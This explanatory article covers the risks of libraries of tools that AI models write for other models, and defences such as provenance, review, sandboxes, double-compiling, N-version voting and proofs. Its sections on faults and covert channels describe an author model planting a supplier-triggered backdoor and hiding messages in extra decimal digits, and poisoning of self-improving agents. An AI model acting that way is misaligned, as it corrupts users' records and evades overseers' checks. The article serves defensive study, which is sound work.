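# Securing libraries of AI-written tools against backdoors and silent corruption

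## How models write tools that other models run

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, calls programs and reads their output. A tool library is a store of reusable code from which an agent retrieves tools for new tasks. Programmers have long written such libraries for one another, and since 2023 language models have also written tools that other models run. The *author model* is the model that writes a tool, and the *executor* is the model or plain program that later runs it. This arrangement is meant to save money, because an expensive model works out a procedure once and an executor that usually costs far less per call repeats it. The code therefore keeps running long after the author model has finished, often without anyone monitoring it.

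Suppose a company's bookkeeping agent has to total invoices in several currencies. A capable model takes the first batch and writes a short function that looks up the exchange rate for the date on each invoice and multiplies. It runs the function on a few invoices whose totals it can check, fixes what fails, and saves the result with a description such as "converts an amount from one currency to another at a given day's rate". A week later, an invoice arrives in Swiss francs, and a cheaper model has the job. The library software turns the new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts of similar meaning, and returns the stored tools whose descriptions lie nearest. The cheaper model picks the converter, fills in the amount, the currencies and the date, and runs it without having to read the code.

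### From tool makers to skills

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work this way, with GPT-4 writing the tools and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo using them. GPT-4 received three solved examples of a task and wrote a Python function to solve them. If the function crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. It then turned three new examples into unit tests, short programs that call the function and compare its answer with the known one. GPT-4 bundled the function with those sample calls and passed them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which only had to turn each new question into a function call.

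Tools written by GPT-4 brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy close to GPT-4's. On a puzzle about ordering five objects, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 66.4% with step-by-step reasoning to 79.7% with GPT-4's tool. It improved from 20.4% to 92.2% on completing bracket sequences and from 18.9% to 100% on finding a free meeting slot. GPT-4 with the same tools scored 86.6%, 87.5% and 100%. If a call to GPT-4 costs C and a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo costs c, n questions cost on the order of nC with GPT-4 alone and nc + C with a stored tool. C was more than fifteen times c at the time, so the saving approaches that factor as n grows. A third model, the dispatcher, compared each question with the descriptions of existing tools, then chose one or requested a new one. It found the right tool for about 95% of questions.

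The tests used only three examples, which can't cover much, and when one failed, GPT-4 corrected the test's call to the function, not the function itself. Error messages led GPT-4 to correct a mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the author model, it failed all five attempts at each of three harder tasks, mostly because its functions were too narrow and might work only on the examples it had seen. Cai and colleagues warned that models might produce tools that are "suboptimal, incorrect, or even potentially harmful", and left how to check tools in real settings as an open problem.

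In the same month, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described a library that grows as the agent works. GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing programs. It revised each program for up to four rounds, using messages from the game and errors from the code interpreter. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the system stored the program in the library, indexed by the embedding of a description that GPT-3.5 had written. For every new task, the system fetched the five programs with the nearest descriptions and put them in GPT-4's prompt. The prompt also asked for generic functions that later, more complex ones could reuse, and GPT-4 built new programs out of old ones.

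In a fresh game world, Voyager solved four unfamiliar tasks in all twelve attempts with its library and in eleven of twelve without it, so the library mostly made it faster, cutting the average number of prompting rounds needed to build a compass from 26 to 18. Another agent system, AutoGPT, solved none of the four tasks by itself but succeeded in four of twelve attempts when it could use the library Voyager had written for itself. But a program entered the library after completing its task just once, as judged by another copy of the model that wrote it, and nobody checked what the program would do in other situations.

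The usual unit today is the *skill*, a stored package of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill more formally by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that produces the actions, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which others call it. Under this definition, a single web search is a tool rather than a skill because it involves no decisions of its own, and a plan is not a skill because the agent discards it after use. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) found the word "skill" used for six different things, from program code to adjustments of a model's weights. Its collection of 124 papers also indicates how fast the subject has grown, with 2 papers from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

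In coding agents, a skill is typically a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and, if needed, scripts. Anthropic developed the format and released it as an open standard, Agent Skills, which a growing number of agent products have adopted. According to Anthropic's engineering blog, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill when it starts, and opens the full instructions only when a task seems to call for them. The model therefore chooses from a list it has read, whereas Voyager's software searched for skills using embeddings. In both cases, the choice depends on the description.

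People write many of these skills, but agents write them too. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a command that gets a software project running from a clean start, records which installation commands and settings worked, and saves the recipe as a skill in the project's files. Later runs, and any other agent working on the project, follow that recipe. The command that checks whether a code change works can also record a recipe, which replaces Anthropic's own checking skill if the agent saves it at the top level of the project. Edits to a skill's text take effect without restarting the session. A skill file can also contain commands that Claude Code runs before the model reads the file. Cloud sessions, including scheduled ones, load the skills stored with the project, so a recipe that one agent wrote can steer another that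 is running unattended.

### What a stored skill costs and saves

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, October 2026), a study of simulated robot arms, gives the most detailed accounts of models writing tools for other models. Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, wrote skills for tasks such as placing a phone on its stand on a cluttered table. It wrote two drafts of each skill, and the researchers' software ran both on about forty table layouts and kept the better one. If that draft fell short, Claude repaired it over several rounds. Once the skill's files were final, the software drew 100 layouts for a final test. To pass, a skill needed at least 95 successes and no safety aborts, which occurred when, for instance, an object fell off the table or left the permitted workspace. A passing skill was frozen as a package, and before each later run the software checked its files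 against stored hashes, short fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone had altered a file.

Seven of twenty such campaigns produced a frozen skill. Those seven cost between $4.29 and $8.22 each in model fees, and five needed no repair. The failed campaigns cost more. All twenty together cost $384, or about $55 per frozen skill.

Bai and colleagues then ran three of the frozen skills on 50 new layouts each, with and without a model. Plain software executed the code in the runs without a model, and 148 of 150 succeeded. In the other runs, a cheap model, DeepSeek-flash, read the skill's description and chose which of its functions to call, without reading the code. Of these, 147 of 150 succeeded, with model fees of $0.00028 to $0.00054 per run.

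The cost per run is the price of writing the skill divided by the number of runs, plus the fee for each run. With the cheap model, the phone skill costs $5.46 / 100 + $0.00054, or about 5.5 cents, per run over 100 runs, and $5.46 / 1,000 + $0.00054, or 0.6 cents, per run over 1,000 runs.

| Skill | Cost to write | Successes with no model | Successes with DeepSeek-flash | Cost per run over 100 runs | Cost per run over 1,000 runs |
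| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a can to a pot | $7.99 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | $0.080 | $0.0083 |
| Place a phone on its stand | $5.46 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 | $0.055 | $0.0060 |
| Stack two bowls | $6.75 | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 | $0.068 | $0.0070 |

The costs in the table assume DeepSeek-flash as executor, and using no model at all would save almost nothing more. Including each skill's share of the failed campaigns makes a much bigger difference. At $55 a skill, a run costs about 55 cents over 100 runs and 5.5 cents over 1,000. It is unclear how soon that pays off, because the study didn't properly measure the alternative, in which a strong model controls the robot directly on every run. The author model tried this twice, at $4.77 per run, and failed both times. If direct control did work at that price, even a $55 skill would pay for itself within a dozen runs.

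The exam could miss skills that rarely trigger a safety abort, which matters for any library of this kind. A skill with no safety abort in 100 runs could still have a true abort rate as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence, and a skill that aborts once in 100 runs on average has a 37% chance of passing. The bowl-stacking skill passed without an abort, but in the reuse runs it aborted once in 50 with no model and twice in 50 with DeepSeek-flash.

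Similar savings appear outside robotics. In *SKILL-DISCO*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o distil its own successful runs into Python skills, then gave these unchanged to smaller models. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only world, the skills raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 54.5% to 98.5%, above GPT-4o's 96.3% without skills, and cut its cost per task from $0.00061 to $0.00036. On WebArena, a harder set of tasks on realistic websites, Qwen3.5-9B gained less than three percentage points, GPT-4o-mini did not improve, and 21.5% of skill calls ended in an error.

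*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest comparison of skills in coding agents. The researchers, who work for Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry, generated about 1,000 tasks from about 500 published skills. They ran 19 combinations of model and agent software on the tasks with and without the skill. With a skill, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 scored 91.1 out of 100 at $0.89 per task. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.7 at $3.26.

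Those scores average two measures: whether the agent completed the task, and whether it did so in the way the skill prescribes. On completion alone, most of the models already did well without any skill (GLM 5.1 scored 90.3, Opus 4.8 93.3), so the skills mainly taught them to work in the prescribed way. Shaposhnikov and colleagues concede that their design favours the condition with a skill. They also told the agents that the relevant skills were available, so the agents didn't have to find the right one, and a single model graded everything. The differences between executors are still informative. Given the same skills, Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 for following the instructions and Kimi K2.6 scored 60.1. An instruction in the converter's skill, such as "check the invoice date first", is much less useful if the executor skips a good part of what it reads.

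Not every library helps. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which carefully curated skills raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that models generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Guo and colleagues saw a far larger drop when they left out the step that merges similar procedures, which left GPT-4o with 43 overlapping skills to choose from instead of 5. GPT-4o then solved 53.0% of the household tasks, compared with 96.3% when it had no skills.

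### Four ways stored code goes wrong

Model-written tools are often faulty, and one way a fault can get into the converter is *sabotage*, in which the model that writes the tool makes it wrong on purpose. For example, the converter might return correct amounts for every supplier except one, whose invoices always come out slightly low. This is a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular condition, in this case the supplier's name. Tests miss it unless they happen to include that supplier.

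An author model can also add harmful code without meaning to. Suppose an outsider publishes a routine that looks up exchange rates but also sends a copy of each invoice to a stranger, and the author model copies it into the converter. *Poisoning* means planting harmful material where a model will learn from it, retrieve it or copy it. Bai and colleagues reviewed transcripts of 58 campaigns from an early version of their set-up, before they had isolated the campaigns from one another. In five, the author model had read and copied code, notes or scores from other campaigns on the same machine. Nobody had planted that material, but planted code could spread the same way.

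A *latent bug* is an unintended fault that stays unnoticed until certain inputs or circumstances arise. Many payment systems state amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so 50 euros appears as 5,000 cents. Suppose the converter first divides every amount by 100. This is correct for euros, dollars and pounds, the currencies in the author model's tests. But the yen has no smaller unit in use, so an invoice for 5,000 yen enters the books as 50 yen. This is a *silent error* because the result looks normal and no error message appears. *Silent corruption* is the damage that builds up if the wrong figure goes into the monthly accounts and from there into a tax return.

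The fourth kind of fault is a *covert channel*, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. The tool could convert every amount correctly to the cent and still hide a message for another program, or for a later run of the same model, in a detail of the output that people ignore, such as extra decimal places. Checking the totals would not reveal the message.

A supplier's invoices may come out low because of a backdoor or a rounding mistake, and the code alone may not show which. The two faults need different remedies. More tests with unusual currencies would expose the yen bug, but they are a weak defence against an author model that inserts a backdoor and also writes the tests. In both of the 2023 systems, the author model or another copy of it did the checking.

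### What changes once the code is stored

A model that converts each invoice from scratch also makes mistakes, but they tend to vary between invoices, and some will look odd enough for someone to notice. The stored converter gets every yen invoice wrong in the same way until someone repairs the file. An exam of 100 runs without an abort cannot rule out an abort rate of 3.6%, which would mean about 36 aborts in 1,000 runs. If other tools call the converter, as later programs in Voyager's library called earlier ones, the fault spreads to the expense report and the price comparison, and to any other agent that uses the library.

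The author model is no longer present when the executor runs the tool. While writing the tool, the author model had the task, the test data and its own reasoning, whereas the executor gets a description. Bai and colleagues had the author model record its design decisions in a separate file, but the frozen package leaves that file out, so the executor, DeepSeek-flash, worked from the description alone. An executor in that position can catch a fault only by noticing that a result looks wrong, which executors often fail to do.

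Software engineers have dealt for decades with code whose authors they can't question, and several of their practices also apply to AI-written tools. *Provenance* is a verifiable record of who or what made a piece of code, how, and from what materials. Once the yen bug is discovered, the company can use this record to find every other tool that came from the same source. *Review* means that a person or program other than the author examines the code before agents may use it. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. A converter that can reach only the table of exchange rates cannot send invoices to a stranger, but it can still wrongly turn 5,000 yen into 50.

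## What can be proved about code from an author you do not trust

Reviewing a stored tool means reading its source code, the text that a programmer or a model wrote. For many languages, a program called a compiler translates that text into an executable, the machine instructions that the computer runs. A reviewer who approves the source code therefore relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully.

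### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how that reliance can fail. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, gave it as his Turing Award lecture and built the argument in three stages.

The lecture begins with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can contain any amount of extra material, which is copied too.

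Thompson then pointed out that the C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose a programmer wants C to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The compiler's source has to state the number 11 once. After that version is compiled, the programmer can replace the number with the symbol, because the compiler already translates the symbol to 11. The number is no longer in the source code, but each later compiler gets it from the compiler that compiled it.

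In the last stage, Thompson used the same trick to hide a backdoor. He altered the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and compiled it into a version that also accepted a password he chose. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised when the compiler itself was being compiled and inserted both alterations into the output. After compiling this source once, he could delete both alterations from it. The resulting compiler still added the backdoor to the login program and both alterations to new copies of the compiler, even when the source code of both programs was clean.

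Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that his attack could have used any program that handles other programs instead of the compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates this with a utility that runs after the compiler.

The problem is smaller for Python scripts, which make up many of the tools in an agent's library. A program called an interpreter reads the stored text each time the tool runs, so there is no separate executable to hide anything in. The interpreter could still be compromised, but it is one widely used program, and there is a method for checking it.

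### Compiling everything twice

The method is *diverse double-compiling*. Henry Spencer proposed it in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out and proved that it does its job. Suppose a company has a compiler's executable, A, and the source code, s, from which A supposedly came. In the simplest case, where the compiler compiled itself, the check takes three steps:

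1. Compile s with a different compiler, T, that the company has good reason to trust. Call the result stage 1.
2. Compile s again, this time using stage 1 as the compiler. Call the result stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) is the result of compiling source code s with compiler X, then stage 1 is c(s, T), stage 2 is c(s, stage 1), and the test is whether stage 2 equals A. If an older compiler produced A, stage 1 is compiled from that older compiler's source code instead of s.

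Stage 1 and A will almost certainly differ as files, because T and the original compiler translate code differently. But if A has not been tampered with, both are translations of the same program and must behave alike. Two C compilers, for example, will translate a program that adds 2 and 2 into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. Here the program is a compiler, its input is s, and its output is another compiler, so the two outputs should be identical. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T doesn't, stage 2 won't contain them either, and the comparison will fail.

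Wheeler proved formally that if stage 2 equals A, and the method's assumptions hold, then A corresponds exactly to its source code. He also proved that an honest compiler passes under normal conditions. The method exposed a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and cleared GCC, a large compiler in everyday industrial use. GCC failed at first because its build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, contrary to its documentation. A mismatch therefore calls for investigation but doesn't by itself prove an attack.

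The proof assumes that nothing in T, in the machine it runs on or in the comparison program would distort this compilation. It also assumes that T implements the programming language as s requires, and that the compiler under test is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. T can be slow, and can even be malicious in ways that don't affect this compilation. To escape detection, an attacker must plant matching alterations in every compiler that the defender might choose as T, usually without knowing which one that will be.

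Even a perfect match shows only that the executable does what the source code specifies. If the source code contains a backdoor, the executable has it too, so someone still has to read the source.

### A model in the compiler's place

In *Beyond Trusting Trust*, McDanel (2025) replaces Thompson's compiler with a language model. The user's request corresponds to the source code, and the finished tool corresponds to the executable. McDanel considers this version harder to deal with because an expert can analyse a compiler's instructions, but nobody can reliably find a hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does.

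Diverse double-compiling doesn't carry over to code written by language models. Models normally choose each word with some randomness, so the same request produces different code on different runs. A developer can switch the randomness off, but there would still be no single right output for a bit-for-bit comparison to check. A programming language defines what source code means, and every correct compiler must preserve that meaning. A request such as "Write a tool that converts invoices into euros" leaves more open. Two correct converters might round at different steps or handle a missing exchange rate differently. It is also hard to say what would justify trusting a second model the way Wheeler trusts T.

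The problem is easier than Thompson's in one respect, because the model's output is source code that a reviewer can read. But Wheeler points out that people can write source code that looks correct and does something else, and that programmers have held contests to do this. Simple measures, such as reformatting the code before review, defeat some of these tricks.

The self-perpetuating part of Thompson's attack has a counterpart in agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested three such agents by poisoning the practice tasks they used to evaluate and improve themselves. In some set-ups, later versions of the agent wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, and often kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The attack was much less reliable than Thompson's. With one agent, it worked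 only after the researchers changed an internal prompt that a real attacker could not have reached, and it failed with many combinations of weakness and model.

McDanel suggests having several models write the same code and keeping the version to which the other models assign the highest average probability per word. McDanel ran no experiment but names two conditions for this to work. The models must have different enough origins that they don't share the hidden fault, and the malicious part must be large relative to the whole, because a one-line backdoor in a long tool would hardly change the average. Comparing the tools' behavior looks more promising than comparing their text.

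### A second author

In N-version programming, several authors write a program to the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system takes the majority answer. Suppose two currency converters each get one invoice in 1,000 wrong. Comparing their results would expose almost every mistake as long as their failures are independent, because both would then fail on the same invoice only once in a million.

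*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random ones. A follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reported that the programs were individually very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry, accounted for most of these joint failures. Knight and Leveson's later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stressed that the experiment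 had examined only one aspect of multi-version programming, the independence of failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million-case run. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent software often made no difference, as 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same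 inputs.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless call the approach useful, because a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and any two better programs will outvote it. Without that program, the 387 drops to about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, since two programs that make the same mistake outvote the third.

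*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering twelve models and 224 programming problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they would share F₁ × F₂ / T failures on average by chance. For instance, two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests would share an average of 0.8 failures. The programs in the study shared many more failures than this. The excess was greatest on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where checking one program against another would be most useful.

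Nogueira and colleagues also calculated that voting among three programs by different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for three programs by the same model. Rewording the prompt hardly helped, and no combination beat the best single model. The twelve models did not include the strongest available, and it isn't clear whether better models would improve or worsen the results. In this study, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the opposite in the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and more accurate models agreed more often. Nogueira's measure is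 more relevant to a tool library because it concerns programs that fail the same tests, but the study covered far fewer models.

More recent evidence from outside programming also gives little support to voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98.4%.

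For the currency converter, a second author is a weak defence against the yen bug, because dividing every amount by 100 is a natural mistake that two models could easily both make. A second author can be a stronger defence against a backdoor. Wheeler, explaining why Knight and Leveson's result doesn't undermine diverse double-compiling, points out that two authors may well share an honest mistake, but an independent author is extremely unlikely to insert the same deliberate alteration by accident. If the company runs both converters on every real invoice, their totals will differ the first time the backdoor lowers one. If it compares them only on test invoices, before admitting the tool to the library, the comparison is no better than ordinary tests at finding the backdoor.

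Running stored code costs almost nothing, so the main expense would be paying for a second tool. The protection depends on the two tools having independent authors, and it disappears if both authors are copies of the same model or copied from the same poisoned source. Testing cannot make a company certain that the tools will fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

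### What a checking program can decide

No program can read every possible tool and always report correctly whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

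No checker can always tell whether a program converts currencies correctly, because it could then be used to tell whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then converts currencies correctly. The new program is a correct converter if P stops, but it never reaches the conversion if P runs forever. Checking whether the new program is correct would therefore determine whether P stops.

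The theorem still leaves room for many useful checks. A checker can return "can't tell", and a library can refuse every tool that gets this result, though it will lose some good ones. The library can also require tools to be written in a restricted programming language in which every program is certain to stop. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the text itself, such as whether a script mentions a particular network function, although the answers may not settle what the script can do. A sandbox blocks forbidden actions when the code attempts them, so it doesn't need to predict what the code will do. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is correct.

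The untrusted author can supply the proof. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) describes proof-carrying code, an approach from 1997 in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it meets stated safety conditions. The recipient's computer checks the proof step by step. The check is mechanical, although finding a proof can be very hard, and a false proof fails no matter who wrote it. The recipient has to trust the checker and the stated conditions, but not the author. This suits a library of model-written tools well, because the model that writes a tool also has to find the proof.

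For the converter, the specification might require that the output always equals the amount times the stored exchange rate for that date, rounded to the official number of decimal places. A proof of this would exclude the backdoor, because an output that depends only on the amount, the currencies and the date can't change with the supplier's name. Nobody would have to guess which name to test. The same proof would exclude the yen bug if the specification treats yen correctly. But if the person who wrote the specification also believed that yen come in hundredths, the proof would certify a converter that is wrong on every yen invoice. Such a mistake is plausible, since Ron and colleagues traced some of their programs' failures to an ambiguity in the specification.

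Proofs of this kind also don't show whether the exchange rates in the table are right. They don't cover the written instructions in a skill either, because no formal rules determine what an executor model will do after reading English text.

### Covert channels

A tool can meet its specification and still leak information through whatever the specification leaves open. Lampson (1973) described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote and wants to be sure that the program passes none of it on. The customer may notice if the program does its job badly, but Lampson warns that there will generally be no sign if it leaks the data.

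The program could write the data to a file that its owner can read, or hide it in something it legitimately sends to the owner, such as the bill for its services. It could also communicate through an effect not intended for that purpose. For example, it could alternate between working hard and idling to slow the computer down in a pattern that another program measures. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for this last kind, but later writers apply it more broadly. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, also mention power consumption and the locks that programs use to take turns with a file. Confinement must cover every other program that the tool calls, which matters in a library where tools are built from other tools.

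Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that a system can close off files and ordinary outputs with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channels seems to slow it unreasonably. The US government settled for limiting the speed of these channels. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985) classed a covert channel as "high" bandwidth if it could carry more than 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings.

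At a limit of one bit per second, code can still leak about 10 kilobytes a day, or several pages of text, and a 256-bit encryption key in under five minutes. The limit therefore protects large archives more than it protects passwords.

For a stored tool, it makes more sense to count bits per run. One unread decimal digit in the converter's output can carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so a thousand invoices could carry about 400 bytes. A specification that fixes the output to the last digit closes this channel, and so does a rounding step that the author model didn't write. The tool's running time could still carry information. Experiments suggest that language models can hide short messages in ordinary-looking text under favourable conditions, though not reliably. Much less is known about messages hidden in code.

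### Subliminal learning

Models can also influence one another through training data that looks meaningless. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) described the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced and examined it. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats much more often than before, although nothing in that training data mentioned animals.

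In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, training a student model on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50%. The effect was fragile. The share fell to 20% or less when the student's system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed from the one used in training. The effect appeared when the researchers used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. The use of LoRA may not be the full explanation, since Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

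Cloud and colleagues saw subliminal learning when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones. It also happens only through training. Reading or running a stored tool doesn't change an executor's weights, so subliminal learning matters for a library only if someone later trains a model on the stored code. A company might do this to make a cheap executor better at its own tasks. Even then, the author model and the executor would have to be closely related, which is unlikely for a pair such as Claude and DeepSeek-flash, the two models in Bai and colleagues' robot study.

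## Experiments on faults that models write and copy with no attacker involved

An author model can add a dangerous tool to a library without an attacker by leaving out a check that the tool's first task didn't need. The tool works on that task, the agent saves it, and nobody notices the gap until a later task needs the check.

### Tools that worked the first time

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They built 25 cases, each around a different type of security weakness, and in each gave the agent two similar-looking tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive (one file that bundles many others) into a given folder. If the agent wrote a tool for this, the system stored it for reuse. The second task carried a risk. For instance, the new archive might contain a file whose recorded location is outside the folder,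 and a tool that doesn't check locations would write the file there.

Gemini 2.5 Pro read the record of each second task and judged whether the agent had acted unsafely, and why. Sometimes the stored code contained the weakness, and sometimes the code was sound but the agent applied it unsafely, typically by skipping a security check between steps. The eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

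| Model | Stored tool was unsafe | Agent used a safe tool unsafely | All unsafe outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 28% | 76% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 20% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 28% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 34.5% | 31.0% | 65.5% |

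For a library, the split between the two causes matters more than the total. A reviewer who removed every weakness from the stored tools would have prevented at most slightly more than half of the unsafe outcomes, because the tools in the rest had nothing wrong with them. In a separate demonstration, an agent wrote a tool that removes a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. When the agent later ran it on medical records, the tool left in patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone.

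The differences between models are less informative. The best and worst models differ by only five of the 25 cases, or 20 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best score, but it was judging its own work.

The 65.5% average comes from tasks that the researchers chose because they were risky. The rate in a working library also depends on how often such tasks come up, which the experiment did not measure. If one archive in a thousand contained a misplaced file, an agent that mishandled 65.5% of those would cause harm in fewer than one job in a thousand.

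In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed up in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, running 25 such cases with eleven newer models. Here the software retrieved the three stored tools with the closest descriptions, and the agent decided whether to use one. Agents reused a stored tool with an unsafe result in 24% (GPT-5.2) to 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) of cases, with an average of 43%. That is lower than in the earlier study, but the models were different and the samples small, so it is weak evidence of progress.

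Liu and colleagues also report a rate of zero before the agents could build up tools. But an agent with no stored tools can't reuse one, so it would score zero on this measure however badly it did the task. A fairer comparison would have the agent write new code for the risky task. That code might well leave out the same check, in which case reusing the tool would repeat a mistake the model makes anyway.

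Liu's team then added a reminder to the prompt that self-written and reused tools may be unsafe. Across the ten models with reported results, the average fell from 43% to 35%. Half of that improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro, which dropped from 56% to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 40%, and Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 52%. Shao and colleagues had proposed, but not tested, a more thorough defense with two checks: a program that scans each tool before it enters the library, and a second model that checks each reuse in its new context. Only the second check might have caught the medical records case.

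### Weaknesses copied from neighbouring code

An agent may read several of a library's existing tools before it writes another, as Voyager did. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether weaknesses spread this way in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). They gave agents the same task alongside secure code and alongside insecure code, so any consistent difference in the results must come from the neighbouring code.

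In one set of tasks, the agent had to write a new backend application, the part of a web service that runs on the server. The project already contained up to five finished applications, which the agent could read but didn't need. The researchers combined 24 applications with four programming frameworks to make 96 tasks. They also prepared two versions of each existing application with the same functions, one protected against particular attacks and one unprotected. The agent succeeded only if its application passed every functional test and withstood a series of automated attacks.

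Insecure neighbouring code lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with writing the application in an otherwise empty project. The drop was 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 and 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbouring code raised the rate by an average of 4.4 points, so the average gap between the two conditions was 7.8 points. The gap was widest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.5 points.

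The other experiment used real C and C++ code and showed a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues took 20 known memory-safety flaws from five open-source projects. Such flaws let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. They cut out the code where each flaw had been, described what the missing part should do, and asked the agent to fill it in. In one version of the task, similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary check, and in the other version it didn't. The agent succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer triggered it.

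All five agents succeeded far less often when working beside insecure code than beside secure code. Their success rates fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average drop of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, succeeded in 91% of attempts beside secure code and 42% beside insecure code. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the study, showed the same pattern.

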